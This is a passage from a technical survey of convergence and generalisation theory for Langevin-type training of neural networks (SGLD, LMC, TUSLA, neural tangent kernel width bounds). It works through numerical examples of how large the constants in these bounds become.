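Much of the later progress came from two changes to the proof. The 2017 argument compares SGLD with the diffusion over the whole run, so the discretisation error accumulates. Vempala and Wibisono compare LMC with the diffusion one step at a time. With β = 1, they show that

KL(law of w_{k+1}, π) ≤ exp(−η/C_LS) · KL(law of w_k, π) + 6η²dM².

Each step adds a little error and shrinks the error from earlier steps, so the discretisation term in the bound does not grow with the number of steps.

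This proof requires only smoothness and a log-Sobolev inequality, not dissipativity, and it matches known bounds for strongly convex losses. Vempala and Wibisono note that some such condition is necessary, since without one there can be regions that the process takes arbitrarily long to leave. If only the Poincaré inequality holds, their bound on the diffusion's convergence time increases by a factor of about d, given a reasonable starting distribution. To extend this result to LMC, they had to assume that LMC's limiting distribution also satisfies the Poincaré inequality.

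Their theorem has no explicit exponential, but it takes the log-Sobolev constant C_LS as given, and C_LS can itself be exponentially large in β. By a classical result of Holley and Stroock, adding a bump of height h to a convex loss may multiply the constant by up to e^(βh). At β = 5,000, a bump of height 0.01 gives a factor of up to 5 × 10²¹.

The other change is to bound the loss error by the KL divergence without going through Wasserstein distance. Naldi and colleagues use an inequality that bounds the difference in average loss by a constant times √KL + KL/2, so a KL divergence of about ε² is enough to guarantee a loss error of ε. A proof that goes through Wasserstein distance needs a KL divergence of about ε²/C_LS, because the log-Sobolev inequality bounds the squared Wasserstein distance by 2C_LS times the KL divergence. The new bound therefore permits steps larger by a factor of C_LS,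 which reduces the number of steps by the same factor.

Naldi and colleagues also put earlier results into common terms. The table below gives the number of steps needed, with exact gradients, to bring the average loss within ε of the minimum. It omits logarithms, fixed constants and, in some entries, powers of d. The last column uses C_LS = 10^443,000, roughly the 2017 estimate for 100 weights.

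| Result | Number of steps | Digits in the step count |
|---|---|---|
| Raginsky and colleagues | β⁷C_LS⁵/ε⁴ | 2.2 million |
| Zou, Xu and Gu | β²d⁶C_LS⁴/ε² | 1.8 million |
| Kinoshita and Suzuki | β²dC_LS³/ε | 1.3 million |
| Naldi and colleagues | β²dC_LS²/ε² | 0.9 million |

Kinoshita and Suzuki's result has the best dependence on ε, but it needs a larger β, which can increase C_LS exponentially, so the formula understates how much computation it needs. Naldi and colleagues keep β within a logarithmic factor of d/(2ε), the value that even a convex quadratic objective requires. They also warn that writing bounds as e^Õ(d) hides the differences in the table, since the second and fifth powers of an exponential look the same in that notation.

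The improvement matters most where C_LS is small. For a quadratic bowl in 100 weights with curvature 0.1 and β = 5,000, C_LS is 0.002. At ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 25 quadrillion steps for the 2017 proof and about 1 million for the new one. With batch gradients, the new proof requires about β²C_LS/ε² examples per batch, here 5 million, because it also allows biased gradients, whose errors can build up over the run. Naldi and colleagues expect that a proof tailored to unbiased gradients would do better.

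Naldi and colleagues also fixed two weak points in the earlier theory. The 2017 proof of the log-Sobolev inequality relies on a result that needs second derivatives, which a smooth loss may lack at some points, and they give an argument that doesn't need them. They also point out that the constants describing the starting distribution can have a hidden dependence on d. For a Gaussian start with variance 0.1 in each weight, κ₀ is about 0.11d, or nearly 14 million for the model with 124 million weights. A starting variance proportional to 1/d removes this dependence.

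Other recent work extends the method to new settings without removing the exponential factor. *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2025) analyses a version of SGLD that favours flat minima, around which the loss changes little. The step count in its proof contains a factor e^(D(β + d + …)), where D is a constant and the omitted terms include one in d². *RELTA-SGLD* (2026) bounds the excess risk when the gradient grows like any fixed power of the weights, such as the cube in the two-weight network. It keeps the Gibbs bias separate from the error of the algorithm, but its constants still depend on the chosen β.

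### Generalisation bounds that do not grow with time

The 2017 theorem guarantees performance on new data only once SGLD is close to the Gibbs distribution. Other proofs directly bound the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new data and the training loss, at every step. Early versions of these bounds got worse as training went on. One by Pensia and colleagues is of order √(ηk/n). With 60,000 examples and η = 0.01, that expression is about 0.4 after a million steps and 1.3 after ten million, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Following such bounds literally would mean stopping early, although long runs are common in practice.

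*Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) removes the growth with training time from the generalization bound for smooth and dissipative losses. The proof compares SGLD runs on two training sets that differ in one example. When a batch leaves out that example, both runs follow the same gradients, and the diffusion pulls their distributions together. When a batch includes it, the runs move apart by a limited amount. A batch of ℓ out of n examples includes it with probability only ℓ/n, so the distance between the distributions levels off. The resulting bound is of order 1/(n√η) + √η, where η is the step size, and becomes 1/√n if η is proportional to 1/n.

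Its constants still grow exponentially with d in general. For losses whose slope is at most L, with a weight-decay coefficient λ, d drops out of the exponential, but the constants contain the factor

exp(2βL²(M − λ)/λ²).

At β = 5,000, L = 1, M = 10 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is 9.9 million. The factor disappears when λ ≥ M, but weight decay that strong makes the whole training objective convex.

Futami and Fujisawa, in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023), obtained the 1/√n rate without shrinking the step size as n grows, though their constants depend on d, b and m. Dadi and Cevher, in *Generalization of noisy SGD in unbounded non-convex settings* (2025), found a simpler argument that also gives differential privacy guarantees (limits on what the trained weights can reveal about any one example). They run SGLD on two independent training sets and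 split each step's Gaussian noise into two halves.

The gradient and the first half of the noise can increase the KL divergence between the two runs by at most βηS/2. Here S bounds the average squared difference between the gradients from the two training sets. The other half of the noise blurs both distributions and shrinks the divergence by a factor of βC/(βC + η), where C is a log-Sobolev constant that holds at every step. These increases and reductions balance when the divergence is β²CS/2, whatever the step size. If s² measures the spread of the loss across examples, the generalisation gap is then at most

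β · √(s²CS/n).

With β = 5,000, s² = S = 1 and C = 0.002 (the value for the quadratic bowl above), reaching a gap of 0.1 requires about 5 million examples.

The argument needs one constant C that works for every step. Dadi and Cevher prove that such a constant exists for dissipative losses, which also proves what Vempala and Wibisono had assumed. They call dissipativity a crude assumption that often introduces constants exponential in d, so they prove a second bound without it. This bound is polynomial in d and in the log-Sobolev constant C_LS of the Gibbs distribution. As in the faster rates, any exponential growth is now in C_LS.

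One bound avoids the problem completely, because it never requires the diffusion to come close to the Gibbs distribution. Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, consider the diffusion with weight decay matched to the Gaussian distribution ν of the starting weights. The Gibbs distribution π is then proportional to ν · exp(−βF), where F is the training loss without the penalty. The KL divergence to π never increases along the diffusion, a fact that they call a generalised second law of thermodynamics. Writing out both divergences and cancelling the normalising constant gives, for the law ρ of the weights at any time,

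KL(ρ, ν) ≤ β · (average starting loss − average current loss).

So the weights cannot become much more concentrated than they were at the start, and a standard result from learning theory turns this into a generalisation bound. If F₀ is the average starting loss, then with probability 1 − p over the choice of training set, the expected error rate on new data exceeds that on the training set by at most

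√((βF₀ + log(1/p))/(2n)).

The formula does not contain d, M or C_P, and it holds throughout training. For a two-class problem with 60,000 examples, a starting loss of 0.69 and p = 0.05, the bound is 0.19 at β = 6,000. At β = 60,000 it is 0.59, which is above the 0.5 error of random guessing.

A small generalisation gap requires β well below n, but by the worst-case formula, a Gibbs bias of 0.1 requires β of about 50d. With 60,000 examples and β = 6,000, that allows only 120 weights. In linear regression, Harel and colleagues find that the noise does little harm when β is much larger than d and much smaller than n, which is possible only with many more examples than weights.

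Neural networks may avoid this conflict, because the worst-case formula counts every weight. When the loss is a convex quadratic function of the weights, only the directions in which it curves upwards add to the bias, by 1/(2β) each, and networks with more weights than examples can have many flat directions. Harel and colleagues trained such networks on a few small two-class datasets, including versions of MNIST's handwritten digits. By tuning β, they got the training error plus the bound below 0.5, though the bounds were still loose. Their theorem also assumes infinitely small steps, and they expect the error from real step sizes to bring back a dependence on d or M.

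## Whether neural-network losses meet the conditions of those proofs

The theorems on global minima cover losses that are smooth and dissipative. The two-weight network's loss, ½(ab − 1)², is neither. Adding weight decay makes it dissipative but not smooth, and most work on applying Langevin theory to networks deals with the lack of smoothness.

### Weight decay and the pull towards the origin

The loss of the two-weight network is not dissipative. The inner product of the weights with the gradient is 2ab(ab − 1), which is zero on the line a = 0 however large b is, while dissipativity requires it to grow at least in proportion to b². The minima also form the unbounded curve ab = 1, whereas the stationary points of a dissipative loss all lie in one ball. The Gibbs distribution does not exist, because the integral of exp(−βF) over a is √(2π/β)/|b| for fixed b ≠ 0, and the integral of 1/|b|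 over all b is infinite. The Langevin diffusion therefore has no stationary probability distribution to converge to.

Weight decay adds (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss and λ‖w‖² to the inner product of w with the gradient. Since the original inner product, 2ab(ab − 1), is at least −½, the new loss is dissipative with constants (λ, ½). Weight decay also lowers the best product ab from 1 to 1 − λ when λ is below 1. If λ is 1 or more, the best network always outputs zero.

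The same argument works for a linear network with N layers and squared loss. Multiplying every weight by 1 + ε multiplies the output f by (1 + ε)^N, so the inner product of the weights with the gradient is N times the average of ⟨f − y, f⟩, where y is the target. This inner product is at least −N/4 times the average of ‖y‖², so any amount of weight decay makes the loss dissipative. ReLU networks without biases (constants added to a unit's input) scale in the same way, so the conclusion holds for them wherever the gradient exists.

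It can fail for other activation functions, the functions that hidden units apply to their inputs. Lovas, Lytras and colleagues (2021), in *Taming neural networks with TUSLA*, give an example with one hidden unit, whose output is w₂ · arctan(w₁x + S) with a fixed bias S. Suppose S = −5 and the only training example has input x = 1 and target 0. At w₁ = 4, the gradient step moves w₁ towards 5, where the output would be zero. This is away from the origin, and the push grows like w₂², while weight decay pulls w₁ back with a fixed strength. With loss ½(output)² and weight decay λ, the inner product is

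−(0.95 − λ)w₂² + 16λ,

which falls without limit as w₂ grows if λ is below 0.95. A more negative S defeats stronger weight decay.

This example requires a fixed bias. If training also adjusts and decays S, a single unit is dissipative for every λ > 0. With two units, however, dissipativity can fail even without biases. On the same training example, let the inner weights be 100 and 1 and the output weights A and −1.5A. The inner product is then about −0.137A² + λ(3.25A² + 10,001), which decreases without bound as A grows if λ is below 0.042.

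### Steps that overshoot

Weight decay does not make the two-weight loss smooth. It only adds λ to second derivatives that grow without limit as the weights grow.

Gradient descent can therefore diverge. With η = 0.1, no weight decay, no noise and a start at a = b = 5, each weight's gradient is 5 × 24 = 120, so the first step moves both weights from 5 to −7. The next steps take them to 26.6, to about −1,853 and then to about 636 million. Along the line a = b = t, gradient descent diverges from any start with t² > 1 + 2/η, which means t above 4.6 at η = 0.1 and above 14.2 at η = 0.01. Weight decay lowers the threshold on t² slightly, to 1 − λ + 2/η. Each step moves in the right direction, but the gradient grows like the cube of the weights, so when the weights are large enough, a fixed step size overshoots the minimum by more than the original distance to it.

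LMC can diverge even when it starts with small weights, because Gaussian noise is unbounded and every step has some chance of moving the weights past the threshold. If run forever on this loss, LMC diverges with probability one at any fixed step size η, though when η is small this may take far longer than any real training run.

The conditions are harder to meet in deeper networks because the gradient can grow faster with the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) prove in *From Global to Local* that the squared loss of a linear network with N layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. Its gradient can therefore grow like the weights to the power 2N − 1. In a ten-layer network far from the origin, doubling all the weights can multiply the gradient by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000.

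This growth violates the smoothness assumption of Raginsky and colleagues whenever N is above 1. It also violates the main condition in the limit theory of Teh and colleagues, which requires a function V with bounded second derivatives such that the squared norm of the gradient is at most a constant times V. Such a V grows at most quadratically, so the gradient can grow at most linearly.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also cite a 2011 theorem of Hutzenthaler and colleagues, which they summarise as showing that LMC diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly. In the more precise description by Lovas and colleagues, the mean squared distance between the diffusion and its step-by-step approximation goes to infinity as the steps get smaller, even at a fixed finite time. A few runs reach values so large that they dominate the average, however rare those runs are. So a bound on the expected loss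 or the Wasserstein-2 distance (which averages squared distances) can fail even when almost every run behaves well. This is consistent with Hitchcock and Hoogland's finding that SGLD and its relatives gave useful information about the loss near a minimum despite having no global guarantee.

### Taming the steps

Lovas and colleagues repair both conditions at once. Their algorithm, TUSLA, replaces ordinary weight decay with a penalty on a higher power of the weights and divides each gradient step by a factor that grows with the weights:

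w_{k+1} = w_k − η · (g_k + λ‖w_k‖^{2r} w_k)/(1 + √η ‖w_k‖^{2r}) + √(2η/β) ξ_k.

If the gradient grows no faster than the weights to the power q, then r must be at least q/2 + 1. When the weights are small, the denominator is close to 1 and the update is almost the same as SGLD. When they are very large, the penalty dominates the numerator, and the fraction is about λw_k/√η. The step then shrinks the weights by a fraction λ√η and cannot overshoot.

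The two-weight network has q = 3, so r can be 2.5. With λ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and no noise, the first step from a = b = 5 takes both weights to about 4.98 instead of −7. Bringing them down to 2 takes about 190 steps, so the method is stable but slow far from the origin.

Lovas and colleagues tested stability on a loss with one weight and a single minimum at 0.1, starting the weight at 1,000. The loss contained a term of power 4 or 52. SGLD diverged within five steps in both cases, and TUSLA reached the minimum in both. Adam reached it with the lower power but not with the higher one, whatever settings they tried.

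The theory covers networks with any number of hidden layers and with all weights trained, provided that the activation function is smooth and bounded, like tanh (an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1). For every small enough step size, the Wasserstein-1 distance from the Gibbs distribution after k steps is at most

C√η + C′ · exp(−cηk),

and a similar bound holds for the excess risk, with an extra term for the Gibbs bias. No dissipativity assumption is needed, because the penalty supplies it. For n hidden layers, the penalty must have at least the power 2n + 6, which is 10 for two layers and 26 for ten.

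Lovas and colleagues state that their constants grow exponentially with d. The constant C contains the factor e^{1.5κ}, where −κ is a lower bound on the curvature of the penalised loss. For a network with ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten tanh units each, with λ = 0.01 and the lowest allowed penalty power, κ exceeds 10⁴⁵ by the paper's formulas, so the factor has more than 10⁴⁵ digits. A higher penalty power reduces κ, but never below 62 million, which still gives a factor with about 40 million digits. By comparison, the 2017 estimate of C_P for 100 weights had 443,000 digits.

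### Conditions that hold only on average

The 2017 theorem requires each example's loss to be smooth and dissipative, with the same constants for every example. Even linear regression violates this. For an example with input x and target y, the gradient of the squared loss changes by up to 2‖x‖² times the distance the weights w move, so no single smoothness constant M works if inputs can be arbitrarily large. The gradient's inner product with w is at least ⟨x, w⟩² − y², but it does not grow when w moves at right angles to x, so the loss is not dissipative.

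*Nonasymptotic estimates for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics under local conditions* (Zhang, Akyildiz and colleagues, 2019) allows both constants to depend on the example, and requires only that their averages over the data be well behaved. Linear regression meets this requirement if the inputs vary in every direction and do not have too many extreme values. The resulting bound has the same form as the one for TUSLA, with an error of order √η that does not grow with the number of steps.

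However, the word "local" in their title refers to the data. For each example, the gradient must still change by at most a constant times the distance the weights move, everywhere in weight space, so the average gradient is smooth in the ordinary sense. The two-weight network has only one training example, so averaging over examples cannot make its gradient smooth.

Averaging over inputs helps smooth the jumps in the gradients of ReLU units. For example, the derivative of a unit max(0, z + c) with respect to its trainable bias c is 1 if z + c is positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs z are spread evenly over an interval of length 1, moving c by 0.01 changes this derivative for at most 1% of them. The average derivative therefore changes by at most 0.01, even though the derivative for each affected input changes by 1.

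Liang, Neufeld and Zhang's *Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of the Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Algorithm* (current version 2025) requires only that the average size of the change in an example's gradient is at most a constant times the distance the weights move. The algorithm is a variant of SGLD that adds momentum. The gradient and the noise change a velocity, friction damps it, and the velocity moves the weights. The bound on excess risk has errors of order √η and η^{1/4}, an exponentially shrinking term and a Gibbs bias. The constants are again of order e^{O(d)}.

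The condition requires data with a continuous distribution. In a finite training set of n examples, the derivative for one example jumps when c passes that example's value of −z, so the average derivative changes by 1/n over an arbitrarily short distance. The theorem therefore suits a stream of fresh examples better than repeated passes over a fixed set.

Liang and colleagues prove that one kind of ReLU network meets their assumptions. It has two hidden layers, the first with ReLU units and the second with sigmoid units (S-shaped, with outputs between 0 and 1). The first and last weight matrices are fixed at values from an earlier training run, and training adjusts only the middle matrix and the biases. Each middle weight v enters the network as c · tanh(v/c), so its effective size cannot exceed c. The first layer's biases enter in the same way. This removes the difficulty in the two-weight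 network, where each trained weight multiplies another that can grow without limit. The paper also trains ordinary ReLU networks in which every weight can grow, but the proof does not cover them.

Neufeld, Ng Cheng En and Zhang make even stronger assumptions in *Robust SGLD Algorithm for Solving Non-Convex Distributionally Robust Optimisation Problems* (revised in 2026). Because some of the training data may be corrupted, they want weights that work well for the worst data distribution near the observed one. They prove that their algorithm can bring the excess risk below any chosen tolerance, assuming that the data lie in a bounded region and that the gradient of each example's loss is smooth and bounded. The bounded-gradient assumption excludes networks with a trained output layer, because the gradient for the inner weights grows with the output weights.

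The neural network in their application is a single sigmoid unit with three weights and a bias. The algorithm replaces the data space with a grid and sums over the whole grid at every step. With four data coordinates, the nominal grid has 2¹⁶ points, and 25,000 steps took about 114 seconds, compared with 0.45 seconds for ordinary SGLD. For images with 784 pixels and a label, a grid of the same fineness would have 2³¹⁴⁰ points.

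### A theorem for two-layer networks of any width

Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size*, prove a guarantee for a recognisable class of networks without changing the algorithm. Their network has one hidden layer and computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j σ(⟨w_j, x⟩).

Training adjusts the inner weights w_j, which together form a matrix W, while the outer weights a_j stay fixed. The activation function σ must be bounded and infinitely differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives; tanh and the sigmoid both qualify. The only restrictions on the data are that inputs have norm at most B and targets have size at most B_y. The hidden layer can have any width. Because the outer weights are fixed and σ is bounded, trained weights never multiply each other as they do in the two-weight network, and the loss is smooth. The bound on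 M still grows with the width, roughly as the width to the power 3/2 when ‖a‖ is fixed.

The proof uses a condition from the work of the mathematician Cédric Villani. A loss F is a Villani function if it meets four requirements:

- F is infinitely differentiable.
- F grows to infinity in every direction.
- exp(−βF) has a finite integral for every β > 0.
- (β/2)‖∇F‖² − ΔF grows to infinity in every direction for every β > 0, where ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives in each weight.

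The last requirement means roughly that, far from the origin, the gradient is strong enough to overcome the spreading caused by the noise. If F is a Villani function, its Gibbs distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality with a finite constant C_P.

Earlier work by the same group had shown that enough weight decay turns the loss of these networks into a Villani function. With squared loss and a penalty (λ/2)‖W‖², tanh networks need

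λ > 2B²‖a‖².

For logistic loss, the usual choice for two-class problems, the threshold is ½B²‖a‖². Gopalani, Jha and Mukherjee (2024) proved the logistic version in *Global Convergence of SGD for Logistic Loss on Two Layer Neural Nets*. Neither threshold depends on the width if ‖a‖ stays fixed, for example by making each outer weight proportional to 1/√width.

Kumar and colleagues combine the Poincaré inequality with a known convergence theorem for LMC. From a suitable start, the number of steps needed to bring the Rényi divergence from the Gibbs distribution down to ε is of order d³C_P²/ε, with further factors for the smoothness constant. They then follow the 2017 argument to bound the excess risk. If β ≥ max(1, 2/m), it is at most the Gibbs bias from the 2017 theorem plus

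C/n + C″√C_P · ε.

Here C/n is the generalisation gap, with C proportional to C_P, and the last term is the remaining tracking error.

The theorem shows that C_P is finite but gives no value for it, so we cannot use the theorem to compute a number of steps. Kumar and colleagues describe bounding the constant as a very challenging open question.

### How much the required weight decay changes the problem

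A finite-time bound does not require the threshold. The appendix to the same paper proves that these losses are dissipative for every λ > 0, with constants (λ/2, α²/(2λ)), where α is the maximum slope of the loss without weight decay. They are also smooth, so the 2017 theorem applies to them.

The missing constant C_P also has a crude bound. The output of a tanh network is at most √width · ‖a‖, so the squared loss of an example lies between 0 and h = ½(B_y + √width · ‖a‖)². Holley and Stroock's result on adding a bounded term to a convex loss then gives C_P ≤ e^{βh}/(βλ). For a width of 16, ‖a‖ = 2 and B_y = 2, h is 50, so at β = 5,000 the exponent is 250,000. Above the threshold, strong weight decay might give a better bound.

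It often does, because it makes the objective convex. The following calculations do not appear in the paper. The matrix of second derivatives of an example's squared loss has two parts. One is the product of the gradient of f with itself, which never curves downwards. The other is (f − y) times the second derivatives of f. For tanh, the second derivative is at most 0.77 in size, so the downward curvature in this part is at most

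0.77B² · max_j |a_j| · (Σ_j |a_j| + B_y).

Suppose that all the outer weights have the same size, ‖a‖/√width. The smallest eigenvalue of the penalised loss's second-derivative matrix is then at least

λ − 0.77B²(‖a‖² + B_y‖a‖/√width).

At the threshold λ = 2B²‖a‖², the lower bound μ on the Hessian's eigenvalues is positive whenever √width · ‖a‖, the largest output the network can produce, exceeds 0.63B_y, where B_y is the largest possible target. The objective is then strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount. It has one minimum, and gradient descent without noise finds it. The Poincaré constant is at most 1/(βμ). In the example with width 16, ‖a‖ = 2, B_y = 2 and B = ½, the threshold is 2 and μ is about 1.04.

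With unequal outer weights, this conclusion can fail. At width 1,024, if one outer weight accounts for half of ‖a‖² and the others share the rest equally, the curvature at the threshold is about −10B²‖a‖² at some points. Gaussian outer weights, which Kumar and colleagues use in their experiments, are an intermediate case. With these weights in the same example, the general bound still typically shows that the objective is convex at width 16. At width 1,024, the largest outer weight is typically about 3.4 times the root-mean-square one, and the bound just fails to show convexity. For logistic loss with tanh units, the objective is convex at the threshold whenever no outer weight exceeds 0.65‖a‖².

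A second calculation applies whatever the outer weights are. At a stationary point, the pull of weight decay balances the push of the data. Since the slope of tanh is at most 1, this implies

λ‖W‖ ≤ ‖a‖B · e,

where e is the root-mean-square error on the training set. The output of the network is at most ‖a‖B‖W‖, which is at most e/2 at the threshold. Every target is the sum of an output and an error, so the root-mean-square target is at most 1.5e. The squared loss at any stationary point is therefore at least 4/9 of the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Stronger weight decay only raises this fraction. The theorem thus guarantees that LMC comes close to the best penalised solution, but that solution leaves at least 44% of the original loss in place.

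Kumar and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is due entirely to the weight decay. One of their replies is that choosing small outer weights can make the threshold as small as one likes. But this does not help the network fit the data, because the 4/9 limit does not depend on ‖a‖ or B. Smaller outer weights need larger inner weights to produce the same output, and the penalty on the inner weights offsets the lower λ.

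They give two more replies, both from experiments. First, adding noise to the labels changes the final loss, and changing the width changes how training proceeds, which they take as evidence that weight decay does not dominate. But the minimum of a strongly convex objective also depends on the labels and the width, so these results do not show whether weight decay dominates. Second, they report that LMC still performs comparably to AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, when λ is below the threshold. This result is more relevant to practice, but their theorem does not cover this range of λ, where the available bounds on C_P are exponential.

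Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler proof exists for bounded activations. The loss is then a strongly convex penalty plus a function with bounded slope, and a known perturbation argument gives a log-Sobolev inequality for any such sum. They argue that the Villani approach also covers networks where that argument fails, such as those with squared loss and SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU that grows without limit. With enough weight decay, the loss of these networks is still a Villani function, and the Langevin diffusion converges exponentially fast. That result holds only in continuous time. The gradient is no longer smooth in the sense that the proofs for LMC need, and they list convergence of any noisy gradient method with discrete steps on these networks as an open problem.

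## Proofs that depend on a good start and a wide network

The theorems on global minima need the loss to behave well at every point in weight space. Another group of proofs needs conditions only in a ball around the starting weights. If the loss falls fast enough everywhere in that ball, training reaches zero loss before the weights can leave the ball, so the shape of the loss outside it doesn't matter.

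### The kernel that sets the rate

Let f_i be the network's output on training example i and u_i = f_i − y_i its error, so that the squared loss is F = ‖u‖²/(2n). By the chain rule, the gradient of F is the sum of the output gradients ∇f_i, each weighted by u_i/n. Its squared length is therefore

‖∇F‖² = uᵀKu/n², with K_ij = ⟨∇f_i, ∇f_j⟩.

The n × n matrix K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Its entry K_ij measures how much a gradient step on example i also changes the output on example j. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, then uᵀKu is at least λ‖u‖², and so

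‖∇F‖² ≥ (2λ/n) · F.

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇F‖². As long as λ stays above a positive constant, the loss falls exponentially. A region where λ is positive also contains no saddles or poor local minima, because the gradient there is zero only where the loss is zero.

The two-weight network has one training example, so its kernel is the single number a² + b², and the squared gradient equals 2(a² + b²)F. The kernel is zero only at the origin, which is the saddle.

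The difficulty is that K changes as the weights move. A proof has to show that the weights stop before λ collapses.

### Chatterjee's condition

Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a simple test for this. Take a ball of radius r around the starting weights w₀, and let α be the smallest value of ‖∇F‖²/F in the ball, leaving out points where F is zero. If

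4F(w₀) < r²α,

then gradient flow never leaves the ball, converges to a point with zero loss, and satisfies F(w(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) F(w₀). One need not know beforehand that the ball contains a zero-loss point, since the theorem proves that it does.

The reason is that the weights cannot travel far. Along the flow, √F falls at the rate ‖∇F‖²/(2√F), which is at least (√α/2)‖∇F‖. The weights move at speed ‖∇F‖, so √F falls by at least √α/2 for each unit of distance they travel. Since √F cannot go below zero, they can travel at most 2√(F(w₀)/α), which the condition makes less than r.

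In the two-weight network, the start (3, 0) with radius 1 satisfies the condition. The loss there is ½, so the left side is 2. The point of the ball nearest the origin is (2, 0), where the kernel is 4, so α = 8 and the right side is also 8. By the proof's bound, the weights travel at most 0.5. They end at about (3.02, 0.33), roughly 0.33 from the start.

The start (0.1, 0.1) fails the condition for every radius. A ball with a radius above 0.14 contains the saddle, which makes α zero. For smaller balls, r²α is at most 0.00005, while the left side is 1.96. Yet gradient descent from this start with η = 0.01 brings both weights to 0.9 in about 300 steps and then converges to (1, 1), so the condition is sufficient for success but far from necessary.

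Chatterjee proves the same result for gradient descent with a small enough step size. The limit on η depends only on the first derivatives of the loss within distance r of the start and the second derivatives within distance 2r, so the proof doesn't need a single smoothness constant M for the whole plane, which doesn't exist here. For the start (3, 0), η = 0.01 is within the limit, and each step is guaranteed to remove at least 6% of the loss. After 100 steps the loss is at most about 0.001. The true value is a few billionths, so the bound is loose, but it is useful after a practical number of steps.

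For deep networks, Chatterjee starts with the first layer's weights and all biases at zero, positive weights in the middle layers, and large positive output weights. In the two-weight network, this corresponds to a start like (0, 3), which satisfies the convergence condition by symmetry. The positive signs stop products of weights from cancelling, which keeps the kernel's smallest eigenvalue away from zero. The activation functions must be smooth and strictly increasing, but the layers can have any width, even one unit.

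The theorem instead makes a strong assumption about the data. The inputs must be linearly independent, so there can be no more training examples than input dimensions. Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels have 3,072 input dimensions, which limits the training set to 3,072 examples. Chatterjee points out that a network with a single hidden unit can already fit any targets on such data, and he does not claim to cover the usual case of many more examples than input dimensions.

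This theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for random starts. Chatterjee proves that they succeed with positive probability, but the proof needs every weight after the first layer to fall in an interval [2M₀, 3M₀], where M₀ is at least 1. His experiments used a network with two hidden layers of five units, which has 30 such weights. With the usual Gaussian start, where each weight has variance 1/5, the probability that all 30 fall in that interval is below 10^−162.

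He also ran the network from both kinds of start, for 4,000 steps of gradient descent on small synthetic datasets. From the positive start, the loss fell exponentially over several orders of magnitude. From ordinary Gaussian starts, it did not consistently reach zero. The positive start used output weights of 1, although the theorem's explicit formula requires more than 1.25, so the method worked somewhat outside the conditions the theorem covers.

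### How width makes a random start good enough

Practitioners start from random weights, and most theorems of this kind use width to make a random start safe. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, set out the argument in a general form. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the output gradients ∇f_i, so that K = JJᵀ and the smallest singular value of J is √λ. If J changes by at most C_J times the distance the weights move, this singular value cannot fall below half its starting value within a distance of √λ/(2C_J). Inside that ball, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least λ/4. Putting these values into Chatterjee's condition gives

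λ > 4C_J‖u₀‖,

where u₀ is the vector of initial errors and λ is the eigenvalue at the start.

Width helps by shrinking C_J. Take a two-layer network whose output is

f(x) = (1/√width) · Σ_j a_j tanh(⟨w_j, x⟩),

with fixed outer weights a_j = ±1, trained inner weights w_j and inputs of length 1. The kernel is an average over the hidden units, so for a random start it settles near a fixed matrix as the width grows, and λ settles too. But each unit contributes a gradient with a factor 1/√width, so C_J is at most 0.77√(n/width). If e is the root-mean-square initial error, the condition becomes

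width > 9.5 · n²e²/λ².

In this network λ cannot exceed 1. With 50,000 training examples and e = 1, the condition requires at least 24 billion hidden units.

This short calculation follows the steps of the published proofs and gives a smaller power of n than the first theorems did. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018) required a width of order n⁶ for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs no two of which are parallel. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) required n⁴ for deep networks. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song required n²⁴ for deep networks trained by SGD, which Zou and Gu later reduced. Tsipory and colleagues compare these results with later ones. The table omits constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth and on how well separated the inputs are. Its last column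 uses n = 50,000.

| Result | Network | Required width | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song | deep | n²⁴ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Zou and Gu | deep | n¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁷⁹ |
| Du, Zhai and colleagues | two-layer | n⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | deep | n⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli | deep, one wide layer | n² | 2.5 billion |
| Song and colleagues | two-layer | n^(5/3) ÷ input dimension | 22,000 |

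The entries depend on conventions. Song and colleagues, for example, list Zou and Gu's requirement as n⁸ rather than n¹⁷. Their own result requires the number of weights, which is the width times the input dimension, to be of order n^(5/3), or about 68 million here. With 3,072 inputs, that is about 22,000 hidden units. If the outer weights are bounded, the exponent drops to 3/2.

The results of Nguyen and Mondelli and of Song and colleagues hold under the standard scaling that practitioners normally use, in which the initial weights have a variance of about one over the width and no further factor shrinks the output. Real widths are in the thousands or tens of thousands, such as 3,072 units per feed-forward layer in the smallest GPT-2 model and 49,152 in the largest GPT-3 model. A width of 22,000 is therefore realistic, although the true requirement could be much larger once the constants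 are restored. A layer of 2.5 billion units is far wider than any in use.

Some results need closer to n weights in total, but they have drawbacks. Kawaguchi and Huang reach this scaling by training only the last layer, which, as Song and colleagues note, essentially reduces the problem to least squares. Montanari and Zhong also reach it for two-layer networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, by multiplying the output by a large factor.

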